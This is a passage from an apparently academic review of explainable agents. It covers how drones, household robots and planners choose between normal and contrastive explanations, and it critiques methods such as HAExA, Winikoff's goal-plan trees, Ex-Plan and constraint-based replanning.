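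In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always allowed to be there. Billy is allowed in some versions and forbidden in others. The detector goes off either when it senses two people or when it senses at least one. Each participant read one version of this or a similar story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment used improbable events instead of forbidden ones. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the stories, they had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The average ratings were:

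| | Normal cause | Abnormal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken, both causes needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rule broken, either cause enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Improbable event, both causes needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Improbable event, either cause enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Icard and colleagues explain this with a model of how people imagine alternatives. To judge whether Billy set off the detector, people sometimes imagine that he stayed away and check whether it would have remained silent. This tests whether he was necessary. At other times they imagine that he came in and check whether that would have been enough to set it off, even if other things had been different. This tests whether he was sufficient. The more normal it is for Billy to be in the room, the more often they imagine him there. If *p* is the normality of his being there, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

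causal strength = (1 − *p*) × necessity + *p* × sufficiency

When the detector needs two people, Billy's necessity is 1, because without him the detector would not have gone off. His sufficiency equals the normality of Suzy's presence, say 0.8. If Billy's presence is also normal (*p* = 0.8), his causal strength is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. If it is abnormal (*p* = 0.2), his strength rises to 0.96. When one person is enough, his necessity is 0, because Suzy would have set off the detector anyway, and his sufficiency is 1. His causal strength is then *p*, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as his presence becomes less normal.

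The formula also implies that a cause's abnormality should matter more when the other cause is abnormal too. Suppose the detector needs both people and Suzy's presence has a normality of only 0.2. Making Billy's presence abnormal then raises his strength from 0.36 to 0.84, compared with a rise from 0.84 to 0.96 when Suzy's presence is normal. A later experiment with 1,008 people supported this prediction.

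Blame alone cannot easily explain the reversal, because people would then call Billy, the rule-breaker, more of a cause in both versions. But newer experiments have revived the idea that blame plays some part, since they found that people rate somebody as more of a cause for breaking even a silly rule that has no bearing on the outcome. This also counts against Hitchcock and Knobe's account of why the habit is useful, because enforcing a silly rule would not prevent anything. Most plausibly, imagined alternatives account for the reversal, and blame adds to the effect of some broken rules.

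An agent therefore can't rely on always mentioning the most abnormal cause of its behavior. Suppose a drone returns to base when its shift ends or when its battery runs low. Today both happen at once, and only the low battery is unexpected. Icard and colleagues' results imply that people would see the end of the shift as more of a cause. The operator might still prefer to hear about the battery, because it may need replacing. The experiments asked participants how far they agreed that something was a cause, not which cause they would want to hear about.

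### Whose expectation counts

Hilton and Slugoski's participants had much the same expectations about supermarkets, but what counts as normal may differ greatly between a drone, its operator and the company that runs the fleet. An expectation could come from at least four sources, and violating an expectation from any one of them is enough to make a situation abnormal.

A change in the agent's own plan does not by itself call for a contrastive message, although the plan is the easiest standard to check. Suppose that before take-off, drone 1 plans to pass a church tower on the north side, then recalculates and chooses the south side. The two routes take equally long, drones use both every day, the rules permit either, and the operator did not expect either one in particular. A contrastive message about the change would waste the operator's attention.

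An overseer, whether a person or a program, can compare many drones over many days. Suppose drone 2 has used 15 per cent more charge than the others on the same route all week. It plans for the extra use, arrives on time and never drops below the required reserve, so the operator sees a series of ordinary flights. Only a comparison with the rest of the fleet suggests that a motor may be wearing out. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a debate about whether people judge behaviour against what is typical of the individual or of the group. Drone 2 is behaving as it always does, so there is something to report only if it is judged against the group.

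A situation can be abnormal only because it differs from what the user expected. The kitchen robot opened the dishwasher before collecting the cups, but the user had expected it to start with the cups. The robot followed its plan and broke no rule, and an overseer with records of other such robots would have seen them do the same.

Finally, the standard may be a rule. Suppose the city banned flights over a school on Monday, but nobody updated the drones' maps. On Tuesday drone 3 crosses the school grounds as planned. The operator, who has not heard about the ban, sees the usual route, and the fleet's records show the same flight on every previous day. The flight is abnormal only because it is now forbidden.

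If the aim is to answer the user's question, the user's expectation should count most. Miller notes that people tend to ask about what is abnormal or unexpected from their own point of view. Their point of view also affects which causes they consider. Miller describes a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that he drove home by an unusual route tended to wish he had taken the normal one, and those who read that he left work early tended to wish he had left on time. Other participants imagined being relatives of the teenager who drove the truck, and they more often changed something the teenager had done.

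An agent can read its own plan but has to guess what the user expects. People don't automatically fit their explanations to the listener either. *Attribution in conversational context* reports that high self-monitors, people who watch and adjust how they come across, were no more likely than others to tailor their explanations to what the questioner already knew.

The user's expectation is also a poor guide to what the user needs to know. Nobody watching drone 2 or drone 3 would think to ask about the worn motor or the ban, so an agent that explained itself only when the user was surprised would mention neither. Drone 3 broke the law on Tuesday by flying over the school, and the operator was not surprised. If someone updates the maps on Wednesday and the drone flies round the school for the first time, the operator will be surprised and should be told that it is going round the school instead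 of over it because of the ban.

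## How an agent decides which kind of explanation to give

A drone can follow the rule only if it can test for abnormality using its own data throughout a flight. Mualla and colleagues built such a test into HAExA (Human-Agent Explainability Architecture), the software design behind their delivery simulation. They describe abnormal situations as ones in which a robot tends to depart from what its users expect. In their test, however, the drone compares its beliefs and intentions with those it held before the latest update and counts the differences, without considering what users expect.

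### Counting what has changed

The test uses two formulas, one for beliefs and one for intentions:

```
ΔB = reduceRedundancy((B \ B_old) ∪ (B_old \ B))
send an explanation if |ΔB| > θ_Belief

ΔI = reduceRedundancy((I \ I_old) ∪ (I_old \ I))
send an explanation if |ΔI| > θ_Intention
```

`B` is the drone's current set of beliefs and `B_old` is the previous set. `B \ B_old` contains the beliefs that have appeared, `B_old \ B` contains those that have vanished, and ΔB combines the two. `reduceRedundancy` removes redundant items, and the vertical bars give the number left. The designer chooses the thresholds θ.

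If neither count exceeds its threshold, the drone sends nothing. If at least one does, it sends a message. When a major change in beliefs leads to a major change in intentions, the situation is abnormal, and the drone contrasts its new plan with its old one. Otherwise it gives a normal explanation.

For drone 1's turn towards package 2, the sets might look like this:

| | Before the news | After the news | Difference |
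|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Package 1 is waiting; package 2 is waiting; the battery is sufficient | Another drone has delivered package 1; package 2 is waiting; the battery is sufficient | Package 1 is waiting; another drone has delivered package 1 |
| Intentions | Deliver package 1 | Deliver package 2 | Deliver package 1; deliver package 2 |

Each difference contains two items. If both thresholds are 1, the situation is abnormal and the drone gives a contrastive explanation. But the result depends on small programming choices. If `reduceRedundancy` treats the two statements about package 1 as a single changed fact, the belief count falls to 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the drone sends only the normal message.

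### Three ways to word the contrast

For the wording, the drone takes an action a1 from its new plan, an action a2 from its old plan, and the condition C that made the difference, which can be a belief, an intention or both. It therefore has to remember a plan after giving it up. Mualla and colleagues list three forms:

- *a1 and not a2 because of C.* Drone 1 is moving to package 2 and not to package 1, because another drone has delivered package 1.
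- *Not a2 because of C.* Drone 1 is not moving to package 1, because another drone has delivered it.
- *a1 because of C.* Drone 1 is moving to package 2, because another drone has delivered package 1.

They see little use in a message that mentions only the abandoned action, since the drone will have to report its new action soon anyway. They consider the other two messages good candidates. Leaving out "and not to package 1" saves a few words, and they point out that it also turns the contrastive explanation into a normal one.

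That shorter message relies on the operator's memory. An operator who saw the drone heading for package 1 can fill in the missing contrast, but one who has just looked up from another screen will wonder why the delivery of package 1 should send a drone to package 2. The drone still chose its reason by comparing two plans, but its message leaves out the plan that shows why the reason is relevant.

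### The assistant agent

Each drone has information only about its own part of the operation. In HAExA, all drones send their messages to an assistant agent, a program between the fleet and the operator. The assistant agent checks the messages for contradictions, removes unnecessary information and adds information that the drones lacked. It can also turn a normal explanation into a contrastive one.

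Suppose drone 3 is flying to package 9 when a rotor fails. Drone 7 takes over and reports that it is moving to package 9. Because it was idle before, it has no abandoned trip to contrast with this one. But the assistant believed drone 3 was coming for the package, so it can tell the operator that drone 7 is moving to package 9 *instead of drone 3, because drone 3 has a damaged rotor*.

The assistant applies the same formulas to its own beliefs and intentions to decide whether a situation is abnormal. This is easy to picture for beliefs, such as which drone is collecting which package. It is less clear for intentions, because the assistant doesn't deliver anything. For example, a broken rotor changes what drone 3 intends to do, but the assistant may still intend to keep the operator informed.

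The agent can also shorten or remove messages when the operator has too many to read. It checks for this before adding a contrast, so that it doesn't add one it would then have to delete.

The architecture allows for a model of the person who receives the explanations, but Mualla and colleagues left that for future work. In their simulation, neither the drones nor the assistant, despite its wider view of the fleet, kept track of what the operator expected to see.

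### What the counts miss

The drone uses thresholds to decide both whether to send a message and whether the situation is abnormal. It can't use a single test for both, because every message would then include a contrast and the drone would never give a normal explanation. Mualla and colleagues intend it to give some, such as a report that it is charging its battery, but they don't clearly separate the two uses. They define thresholds for sending an explanation, then call a situation abnormal when the changes are above "a certain threshold", which may or may not be the same one. Their flow chart uses a different criterion, which is whether the situation is contrary to the drone's beliefs or intentions.

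The reading I have used so far is probably the closest to what they meant. The drone sends a message if *either* its beliefs or its intentions have changed enough, and adds a contrast only if *both* have. This leaves room for normal explanations, but it runs into trouble with an ordinary delivery:

| What happens | Change in beliefs | Change in intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 picks up package 1 as planned | Package 1 is waiting; package 1 is on board (2) | None (0) |
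| Drone 1 delivers package 1 and sets off for package 2 | Package 1 is on board; package 1 has been delivered (2) | Deliver package 1; deliver package 2 (2) |
| Another drone delivers package 1 and drone 1 turns to package 2 | Package 1 is waiting; another drone has delivered package 1 (2) | Deliver package 1; deliver package 2 (2) |

With thresholds of 1, the drone gives a normal explanation when it picks up the package, which seems right. But the other two events have the same counts, so no thresholds can separate them. After every successful delivery, the drone would announce that it was moving to the next package *instead of* the one it had just delivered.

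The formulas show that the drone no longer has an intention, but not whether it fulfilled that intention or gave it up. A designer could fix this by having the drone record which happened. The criterion in the flow chart would also help, since a successful delivery isn't contrary to anything the drone believed or intended.

Counting also treats all beliefs as equally important. In a few seconds of routine flight, a drone might revise at least five beliefs that the operator doesn't need to hear about: its position, its remaining charge, the wind, the nearest charging station and the distance to another drone. If a motor starts to overheat, only one belief may change. A threshold of 3 would let the five trivial changes through and suppress the serious one. Lowering it to 0 would let the motor warning through, but also every routine change, such as a gust of wind.

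The count also depends on how often the drone updates its beliefs, even though the operator sees the same thing either way. Comparing them ten times a second may reveal one difference at a time, while comparing them once a minute on the same flight may reveal a dozen at once.

A more basic problem is that the drone can only contrast its action with something it had planned to do. In one of Mualla and colleagues' own examples of an unexpected situation, a drone ignores a nearby package because it needs to charge. The operator wants to know why it didn't collect the package, but if the drone never planned to, its old plan contains no such action to contrast with charging.

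The kitchen robot that goes to the dishwasher before collecting the cups is a purer case because it has no earlier plan for the cups. Its intentions change only when the user gives the order, before it does anything strange.

### Explaining what the user would not expect

Wang and colleagues designed their rule with that robot in mind. The robot explains an action if the user would not expect it to follow the previous one. For every action *a*, the robot stores a set *N(a)* of actions that the user expects next. When it adopts a plan, it goes through the steps in pairs:

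```
for each action a in the plan except the last:
    next = the action after a
    if next is not in N(a):
        mark next for an explanation
        add next to N(a)
```

The order of the actions matters because people expect a robot to go through a door after opening it, but not to open a door after going through it. Wang and colleagues accidentally reverse the test in their description of the algorithm, but the algorithm itself applies it correctly.

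The designer can leave the sets empty at first, so the robot explains each new pair of actions once. The designer can also fill them with actions that usually go together or belong to the current task. Each user can have their own sets. Someone who asked the robot to clean the kitchen expects it to go there, but someone else in the house may not know why it is leaving the room.

This gives the robot a simple model of the user, which HAExA's drones lack. Unfortunately, the algorithm does not work on the dishwasher case. Suppose the robot has the following plan and all the sets are empty:

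| Step | Action | Previous action in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the dishwasher | None | No check |
| 2 | Open the door | Go to the dishwasher | Explain |
| 3 | Go to the table | Open the door | Explain |
| 4 | Pick up the cups | Go to the table | Explain |
| 5 | Go to the dishwasher | Pick up the cups | Explain |
| 6 | Put the cups in | Go to the dishwasher | Explain |

The robot explains five steps, including picking up the cups, which the user asked it to do. It does not explain step 1, the only one that puzzled the user, because the algorithm compares actions within a plan, and the first action has no earlier one to be compared with. Filling the sets in advance would remove some of the unnecessary explanations but not add the missing one. Dividing the task into smaller plans would not help either, because going to the dishwasher would then be the first action of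 the plan for opening it.

A simple repair is to treat the user's order as step 0, so that the robot can store "go to the table" as the expected response to "load the cups". Going to the dishwasher is then unexpected, and the robot explains it. This fits Wang and colleagues' existing assumption that people expect actions directly linked to their orders. The stored expectation would also give the robot a foil, the action the user expected instead. Wang and colleagues don't use the sets for this purpose. Their explanations give the conditions behind the robot's action and the steps that will change them, but not the foil.

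The same gap appears when drone 1 abandons its trip to package 1. The drone adopts a new plan, and moving to package 2 is the first action of that plan, so the algorithm skips it. To avoid this, the robot would have to compare each action with the last one it performed, even if that action belonged to a different plan. Wang and colleagues' overview diagram seems to show this version, since it refers only to the last action.

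Learning from a single occasion causes a different kind of error. Suppose the repaired robot has explained once that it goes to the dishwasher first to open the door. A week later the door is already open, but a faulty sensor reports that it is closed, and the robot goes there empty-handed again. The user can see that the usual reason doesn't apply, but the robot doesn't explain itself, because it has already added this pair of actions to its set without recording the circumstances in which they made sense.

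It may not even have learned that correctly, because the algorithm updates the sets when the robot adopts the plan, before it carries out the steps. If the user calls the robot away after step 2, the sets will still include steps 3 to 6, which the user never saw.

An agent that looks at only two actions at a time can also miss some faults. If a robot opens and closes the dishwasher ten times in a row, the repetition needs explaining, even though each action is expected because people expect a door to close after it opens and to open again at some point.

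### When people want a robot to explain itself

Wang and colleagues treat surprise as the sign that someone wants an explanation. In their survey of 33 people, the odds of wanting an explanation more than tripled with each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) also links surprise to wanting an explanation, in the case of household robots that people generally trust. When people ask such a robot "why?", they mostly mean "why not what I expected?"

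In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of situations. They showed 186 participants 16 videos of robots interacting with people and asked how the robot should continue. Participants rated six responses from 1 to 5: apologising, explaining why it had acted as it did, saying what was happening, saying what it would do next, asking for help, and carrying on without comment.

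The videos covered seven types of situation. The table sets them beside the two tests, with the successor test in its repaired form:

| Situation | Videos | Example | Do the robot's own beliefs and intentions change? | Is its next action unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | It brings the tea the user asked for | Only as planned | No |
| Error | 2 | It throws a box off the table while trying to grasp it | Only if it detects the error | Not necessarily |
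| Inability | 2 | It can't reach some crisps on a high shelf | Yes | Probably, if it gives up |
| Suboptimal behaviour | 2 | It takes a long time to grasp something, with needless movements | No | Not necessarily |
| Norm violation | 2 | It drives between two people who are talking | No | No |
| Unforeseen circumstances | 2 | It finds an out-of-order sign on a door | Yes | Probably, if it turns back |
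| Uncertainty | 2 | It is unsure about a location or a path | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except success. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. People wanted explanations significantly more in some situations than in others, but their preferences did not correlate significantly with personal factors such as their general attitude to robots.

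These results support treating normal situations differently, but they give less support to the two tests. In a news item from a doctoral training centre, STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), Wachowiak gives norm violations and uncertainty as examples of when people want an explanation. A robot that drives between two people in conversation breaks a social norm, yet it may be following its plan perfectly, with each movement following naturally from the one before. Neither test would lead it to explain itself, so it would also need some knowledge of social norms.

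However, the study doesn't show that the explanation should be contrastive, because participants rated the general idea of explaining why rather than particular messages with and without a foil. Both "I drove between you because the corridor was narrow" and "I drove between you instead of waiting because the corridor was narrow" would have counted as explaining why.

The other half of the HAExA rule concerns normal explanations, which are close to saying what is happening or what comes next. In a follow-up study, *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024), people often gave such responses only 1 to 3 points. But people who can see a robot bring the tea don't need it to tell them so, whereas an operator who sees only an icon on a map learns more from "Drone 1 is moving to package 2."

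The follow-up also tested whether an agent could choose by asking a language model. The researchers gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the situations and had it rate the same six responses. Its ratings correlated strongly with the participants' ratings, at 0.82 on average and 0.81 for explaining why. But it rated saying what was happening and saying what came next 1.8 points higher than people did, so a robot that followed its ratings would talk too much. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with frames and dialogue from the videos, the average correlation fell to 0.57. GPT-4 described only half of the videos correctly, missing, for instance, that the robot had made people step out of its way.

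GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably do better. The experiment still separates two abilities a robot needs. The robot has to recognise that it has been rude before it can judge whether the rudeness calls for an explanation.

A robot could also avoid the choice by explaining itself all the time. Nair, Rossi and Rossi's *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* reports a study with 85 people and a robot that folded or moved clothes, sometimes making errors or behaving unexpectedly. Short explanations in real time scored highest on how easily people could read and predict what the robot was doing, and detailed explanations when the robot changed its plan came second. This is some evidence against staying silent until something unusual happens, but the two approaches differ in both length and timing, so the ranking doesn't show which one mattered.

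### Before or after a failure

The operator in HAExA learns of a drone's decision after the drone has acted. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot should speak earlier. The robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. An experimenter caused one of three problems: the screw bin was empty, the bin moved while the robot was picking up a screw, or the caddy was out of reach.

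The study compared three versions of the robot. The first reported after the failure that it could not complete its task. The second waited until an action failed and then named that action, for instance saying that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. The third continually checked the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether the camera image was up to date. As soon as an assumption turned out to be false, it stated the problem and what it would be unable to do.

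Each of the 186 participants watched one video of each version, with a different problem each time:

| | Failure only | Reason after the failure | Reason before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Said the robot explained at an appropriate time (1–7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
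| Trust in the robot (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Preferred this explanation | 7 people | 49 people | 127 people |

The early explanations did best on every measure, but they also gave better reasons. A robot that reports an empty bin tells people more than one that reports being unable to detect a screw, regardless of when it speaks. The vaguer reason, though true, misled people. When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of those who heard this reason concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to detect. Only 5 per cent made that mistake when the robot gave no reason.

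The ratings for timing also suggest that content mattered. The robot spoke at the same point in both late versions, but people found the timing more appropriate when it gave a reason. However, they agreed about equally for the two late versions that the robot should have explained sooner, and significantly less for the early one. So speaking early probably did help, although the experiment can't show how much of the improvement in understanding or trust came from it.

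The assumption checks may be more useful to a drone than the timing result. They avoid the main weakness of counting beliefs because the designer specifies which beliefs the plan depends on. A drone flying to package 1 assumes that the package is still waiting. News that another drone has delivered it violates that assumption. A change in the wind usually doesn't violate any assumption, and neither does the drone's own successful delivery. However, LeMasurier and colleagues had to insert the checks by hand, and such a check still wouldn't detect the kitchen robot's surprising but sensible plan.

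A drone that checked its assumptions could tell the operator, before it turned, that it was about to give up package 1. But it would first have to decide how long to look for a solution. One participant in the screw experiment was willing to accept a delay if the robot used it to find another way to finish the job. If a drone reports a blocked route immediately and finds a way round two seconds later, the operator has to read a second message cancelling the first.

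## How an agent works out the contrast

Mualla and colleagues' drones take the foil (the expected alternative) from the plan they have just dropped, so they need another method when the user expected something the drones never planned. An agent can look for the reason it didn't do what the user expected in its tree of options, its log, a second plan built around the user's suggestion, or the rules it has to obey.

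### Everything behind one action

Winikoff starts with the full explanation and then cuts it down. The program needs the agent's goal-plan tree and a record of what the agent did. In the coffee example, suppose Jo gets his own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague could have lent him a card, he has money for the shop, and Ann is not in her office. This time Jo prefers the free kitchen coffee to the good coffee from the shop, although he put quality first in the earlier version.

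To answer "Why did you get your own card?", the program collects four kinds of factor:

- Goals above the action in the tree. Jo wanted kitchen coffee. The program skips goals that merely offer a choice, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee".
- Conditions that held. Jo had a card of his own, and a staff card was available. The program also looks at what earlier actions required, but it leaves out anything the agent brought about itself. Being at the shop, for instance, does not help to explain buying coffee there if the agent walked to the shop to buy it.
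- Options that were closed. Ann was out, so Jo could not get coffee in her office.
- Preferences among the options that were open. Jo preferred his own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That makes six factors, though some trees produce fewer. If an agent tries its options in a fixed order, the program reports only why the earlier ones were closed, because the agent never reached the later ones. If the options exclude one another, the program leaves out the closed ones, because the open one already implies that they were closed.

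### The foil as a filter

Suppose someone asks Jo why he got his own card instead of a colleague's. The program starts with the same factors and removes those that have no bearing on the colleague's card. To do this, it finds the lowest point in the tree that the fact and the foil share, which here is the choice of how to get a staff card. It drops the factors above that point because they would have been the same with either card. It keeps the factors that belong to the choice itself, where Jo decided between the cards, and those below it on the branch for his own card.

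| Factor | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jo wants kitchen coffee | No | He would want it with either card |
| A staff card is available | No | Kitchen coffee requires this whichever card he uses |
| Ann is out | No | This closes the office option, higher up the tree |
| Jo prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | He made this choice before the choice of card |
| Jo has his own card | Yes | Only the option he took requires this |
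| Jo prefers his own card to a colleague's | Yes | This decided between the two cards |

Jo can therefore answer that he had a card and would rather use it than borrow one.

The filter also removes whatever earlier actions required. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. People who ask about an action imply that it was the first one they did not expect, so they don't need the earlier ones explained.

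The method is less selective when a choice has many options, because it keeps a factor for every option at the shared choice, not only for the foil. Suppose drone 1 has to choose among 27 packages, and another drone has already delivered package 1. If the operator asks why drone 1 is going to package 2 instead of package 1, the answer will include that package 1 is no longer waiting. It will also include a preference for package 2 over each of the other 25 waiting packages, which the operator didn't ask about. A designer could fix this by keeping only the factor that concerns the foil's branch.

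### When the user doesn't state the foil

Users often ask "why" without naming an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) had 15 people watch three animated plans and write down their questions. The researchers classed 151 of the 168 questions as contrastive, but only 35 of these contrasted one action with another. The largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan rather than left out, and the researchers also put questions with no stated alternative in this group.

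When no foil is given, Winikoff's program works out an answer for each valid foil and combines the answers, so it leaves out a factor only if that factor is irrelevant to every foil.

A valid foil is an action the agent did not take but could have taken in place of the fact. Checking this directly would mean searching the program's possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The lowest node above both the fact and the foil must be a "choose one", and each must be a possible first action of its own branch.

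Three foils to Jo getting his own card pass this test: borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop does not pass, because Jo would have to go there first.

Unfortunately, combining the three answers brings back all six factors. The tree splits at the top between going to the shop and getting a card, so there is nothing above that point for the filter to remove. In this example, someone who doesn't state the foil gets the full explanation.

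The test can also leave the agent with nothing to say. If a colleague sees Jo walking to the kitchen and asks why, no foil is valid, because going to the kitchen is the second step of its branch. The program has no answers to combine, so it returns an empty one. By Grice's maxims, this makes sense if the colleague watched Jo get his card and didn't object. But a colleague who has only just noticed Jo may well wonder why he isn't going to the shop. The agent could go back to the first step of the branch and answer the question there.

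### How much shorter the answer gets

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, modelled roughly on an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For each action in a tree, the program compared the sizes of the full and contrastive explanations for every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size, so the difference grew as full explanations got longer. Winikoff reports that contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

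This is probably because a full explanation includes factors from every level of the tree and every earlier action, while a contrastive one starts where the fact and foil diverge. A larger tree therefore adds many factors to a full explanation but may add none to a contrastive one.

The test supports the method only for stated foils. It did not measure the combined answers, which save nothing in Jo's case. The random trees also had at most five options at each choice, so the test does not show what happens to a drone with 27 packages.

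### Finding the event that ruled out the foil

Winikoff's program can report that an option was closed, but not when or how it closed. Davies and Esfandiari designed Ex-Plan to find this in the log. It works with agents written in AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents in which each plan has a trigger, conditions and a list of steps. Their household robot has five plans for the goal that its owner should have a beer:

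| Plan | Conditions | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The robot is not at the fridge | Move towards the fridge |
| Fetch | It is at the fridge, beer is available there, and it has no beer yet | Get a beer |
| Order | It is at the fridge, and no beer is available there | Order five beers |
| Return | It has a beer and is not with its owner | Move towards the owner |
| Deliver | It has a beer and is with its owner | Hand over the beer |

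Suppose the owner asks why the robot ordered beer instead of getting one. Ex-Plan proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the fact. The log connects the order with the plan Order.
2. It finds a plan that contains the foil. Only Fetch includes getting a beer.
3. It lists the conditions that Fetch has and Order lacks. These are that beer is available in the fridge and that the robot has no beer yet.
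4. For each of these conditions, it searches backwards from the moment the robot selected Order, looking for the last event that made the condition false. It finds that the robot had just lost its belief that beer was available. It finds no such event for the other condition, because the robot really had no beer.

Ex-Plan then returns a short chain in which the robot lost the belief, selected Order and placed the order. Davies and Esfandiari list only the first condition in step 3, although their own code contains both. This mistake is harmless because step 4 removes the extra one.

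A user may want to hear about an earlier event than the last one before the decision. In another test, a self-driving car turns left instead of taking its usual right. The missing condition is that the car's chosen route goes right, and the last event is that the car dropped that route. Reporting this event comes close to saying that the car turned left because it had decided not to turn right. The informative event, a report of heavy traffic, is further back in the log. Ex-Plan can sometimes trace such causes, but only if the log records enough about how events are connected.

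In a third test, a cleaning robot skips a crowded dining room and cleans the kitchen. Ex-Plan reports that the dining room became crowded and that it was no longer the next room on the list. The first event caused the second, so a user who hears both may think the robot had two separate reasons.

### Choosing a plan by similarity

When several plans contain the foil, Ex-Plan assumes that the user has in mind the one most like what happened, and picks the plan whose trigger and conditions overlap most with those of the plan that ran. One measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

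Suppose the beer robot has a further plan, Cupboard, for getting a warm beer from a cupboard beside the fridge. It requires the robot to be at the fridge, the fridge to have no beer and the cupboard to be unlocked. The trigger is the same for every plan and counts as one item:

| Candidate | Items shared with Order | Different items in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 2 (trigger, at the fridge) | 5 | 0.4 |
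| Cupboard | 3 (trigger, at the fridge, no beer in the fridge) | 4 | 0.75 |

Ex-Plan would choose Cupboard and explain that the robot ordered beer because the cupboard was locked. An owner who expected a cold beer from the fridge would not learn that the fridge was empty. The measure counts against Fetch because Fetch requires beer in the fridge, but the lack of beer there is the difference the owner needs to hear about.

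Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge other limits. Ex-Plan doesn't check whether the plan it picks was relevant when the agent made its decision, and it can miss a foil that diverged from the actual events much earlier. It also searches for something that blocked the foil, but if both plans could have run, nothing blocked it. The reason is then how the agent chooses between available plans, which the log may not record. Winikoff's program can produce an explanation in that case because its tree includes the agent's preferences.

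### Planning again with the foil

If nothing blocked the foil, it might still have led to a worse result. An agent can find out by trying it. Krarup and colleagues do this for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions in advance from a starting point, a goal and a description of the available actions. They turn the user's question into a constraint, have the planner solve the problem again under it, and show the user how the two plans differ.

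Their example is a warehouse with six shelves and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go to shelf 6, and pallet 2 has to go from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot that isn't carrying a pallet must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there. The two robots can't be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 time units.

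| Question | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | Tom must load it at some point | 23.502 |
| Why does Tom go on to shelf 2 when he has finished his work? | Tom must not make that trip | 23.502 |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 instead of loading pallet 2? | Tom must load it at that moment | No plan can reach the goals |
| Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4? | Tom must set it up | 23.004 |

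Krarup and colleagues force an action into the plan by adding a marker that only this action can set and making the marker part of the goal. This requires no changes to the planner.

This method can explain Tom's last trip, to shelf 2, which a search for obstacles can't. The trip gets Tom out of Jerry's way, though it looks pointless because nobody needs anything at shelf 2. Without it, Tom stays at shelf 1 and Jerry can't deliver pallet 2 there. Tom has to deliver it instead, and Jerry waits about 11 units at shelf 5 for Tom to finish at shelf 6.

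The two questions about loading pallet 2 show that the explanation depends on the exact foil. Tom could load it later, which would make the plan 3.5 units longer. If he loads it when he first reaches shelf 6, the plan becomes impossible, because both robots are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and neither robot can set one up. A user who asks "Why doesn't Tom take pallet 2?" could mean either.

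A planner may also satisfy a constraint without putting the suggested action to any real use. When it had to include setting up shelf 4, it sent Tom there first and left the rest of the plan much the same, so nobody used the shelf. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to a goal, the planner had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, and the plan took 29.003 units. The user can't learn from either plan whether there is a sensible use for shelf 4.

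Sometimes the user's idea is better than the original plan. Planners often settle for a good plan because finding the best one would take too long, and adding a constraint may lead them to a better one. Krarup and colleagues found that even automatically generated questions led to better plans surprisingly often. They recommend that in these cases the system acknowledge the improvement and explain where it comes from. An agent that only looked for reasons against the foil would defend the worse plan.

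Comparing the two plans still leaves users to work out some of the explanation themselves. In a second study, 20 people questioned the warehouse plan, and half of them saw the differences between the two plans highlighted. That half were more satisfied with the explanations, giving a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the other half. But some of them still wanted the system to state the logic behind each decision. Because both groups saw the alternative plan, the study shows that highlighting the differences helps but doesn't test whether contrast itself does.

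Replanning also takes time. In a test that added up to 12 constraints one at a time, the planner solved 20 of 30 problems with all 12 in place, but it had up to five minutes for each attempt, which is longer than Mualla and colleagues' busiest drone simulation lasts. The method is therefore better suited to reviewing a delivery schedule in advance than to monitoring flights as they happen.

### When the foil breaks a rule

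A foil may be fast and possible but against the rules. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses the same trial-and-compare approach to explain a hospital rota. Its scheduler adds penalties when a schedule breaks policies, such as minimum staffing or a nurse's preferred days off. If a user asks why Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the program makes a new schedule in which she works that day and checks it for new penalties. The new schedule breaks the policy of starting Zelda's days off on a Saturday, so the program gives this as the reason.

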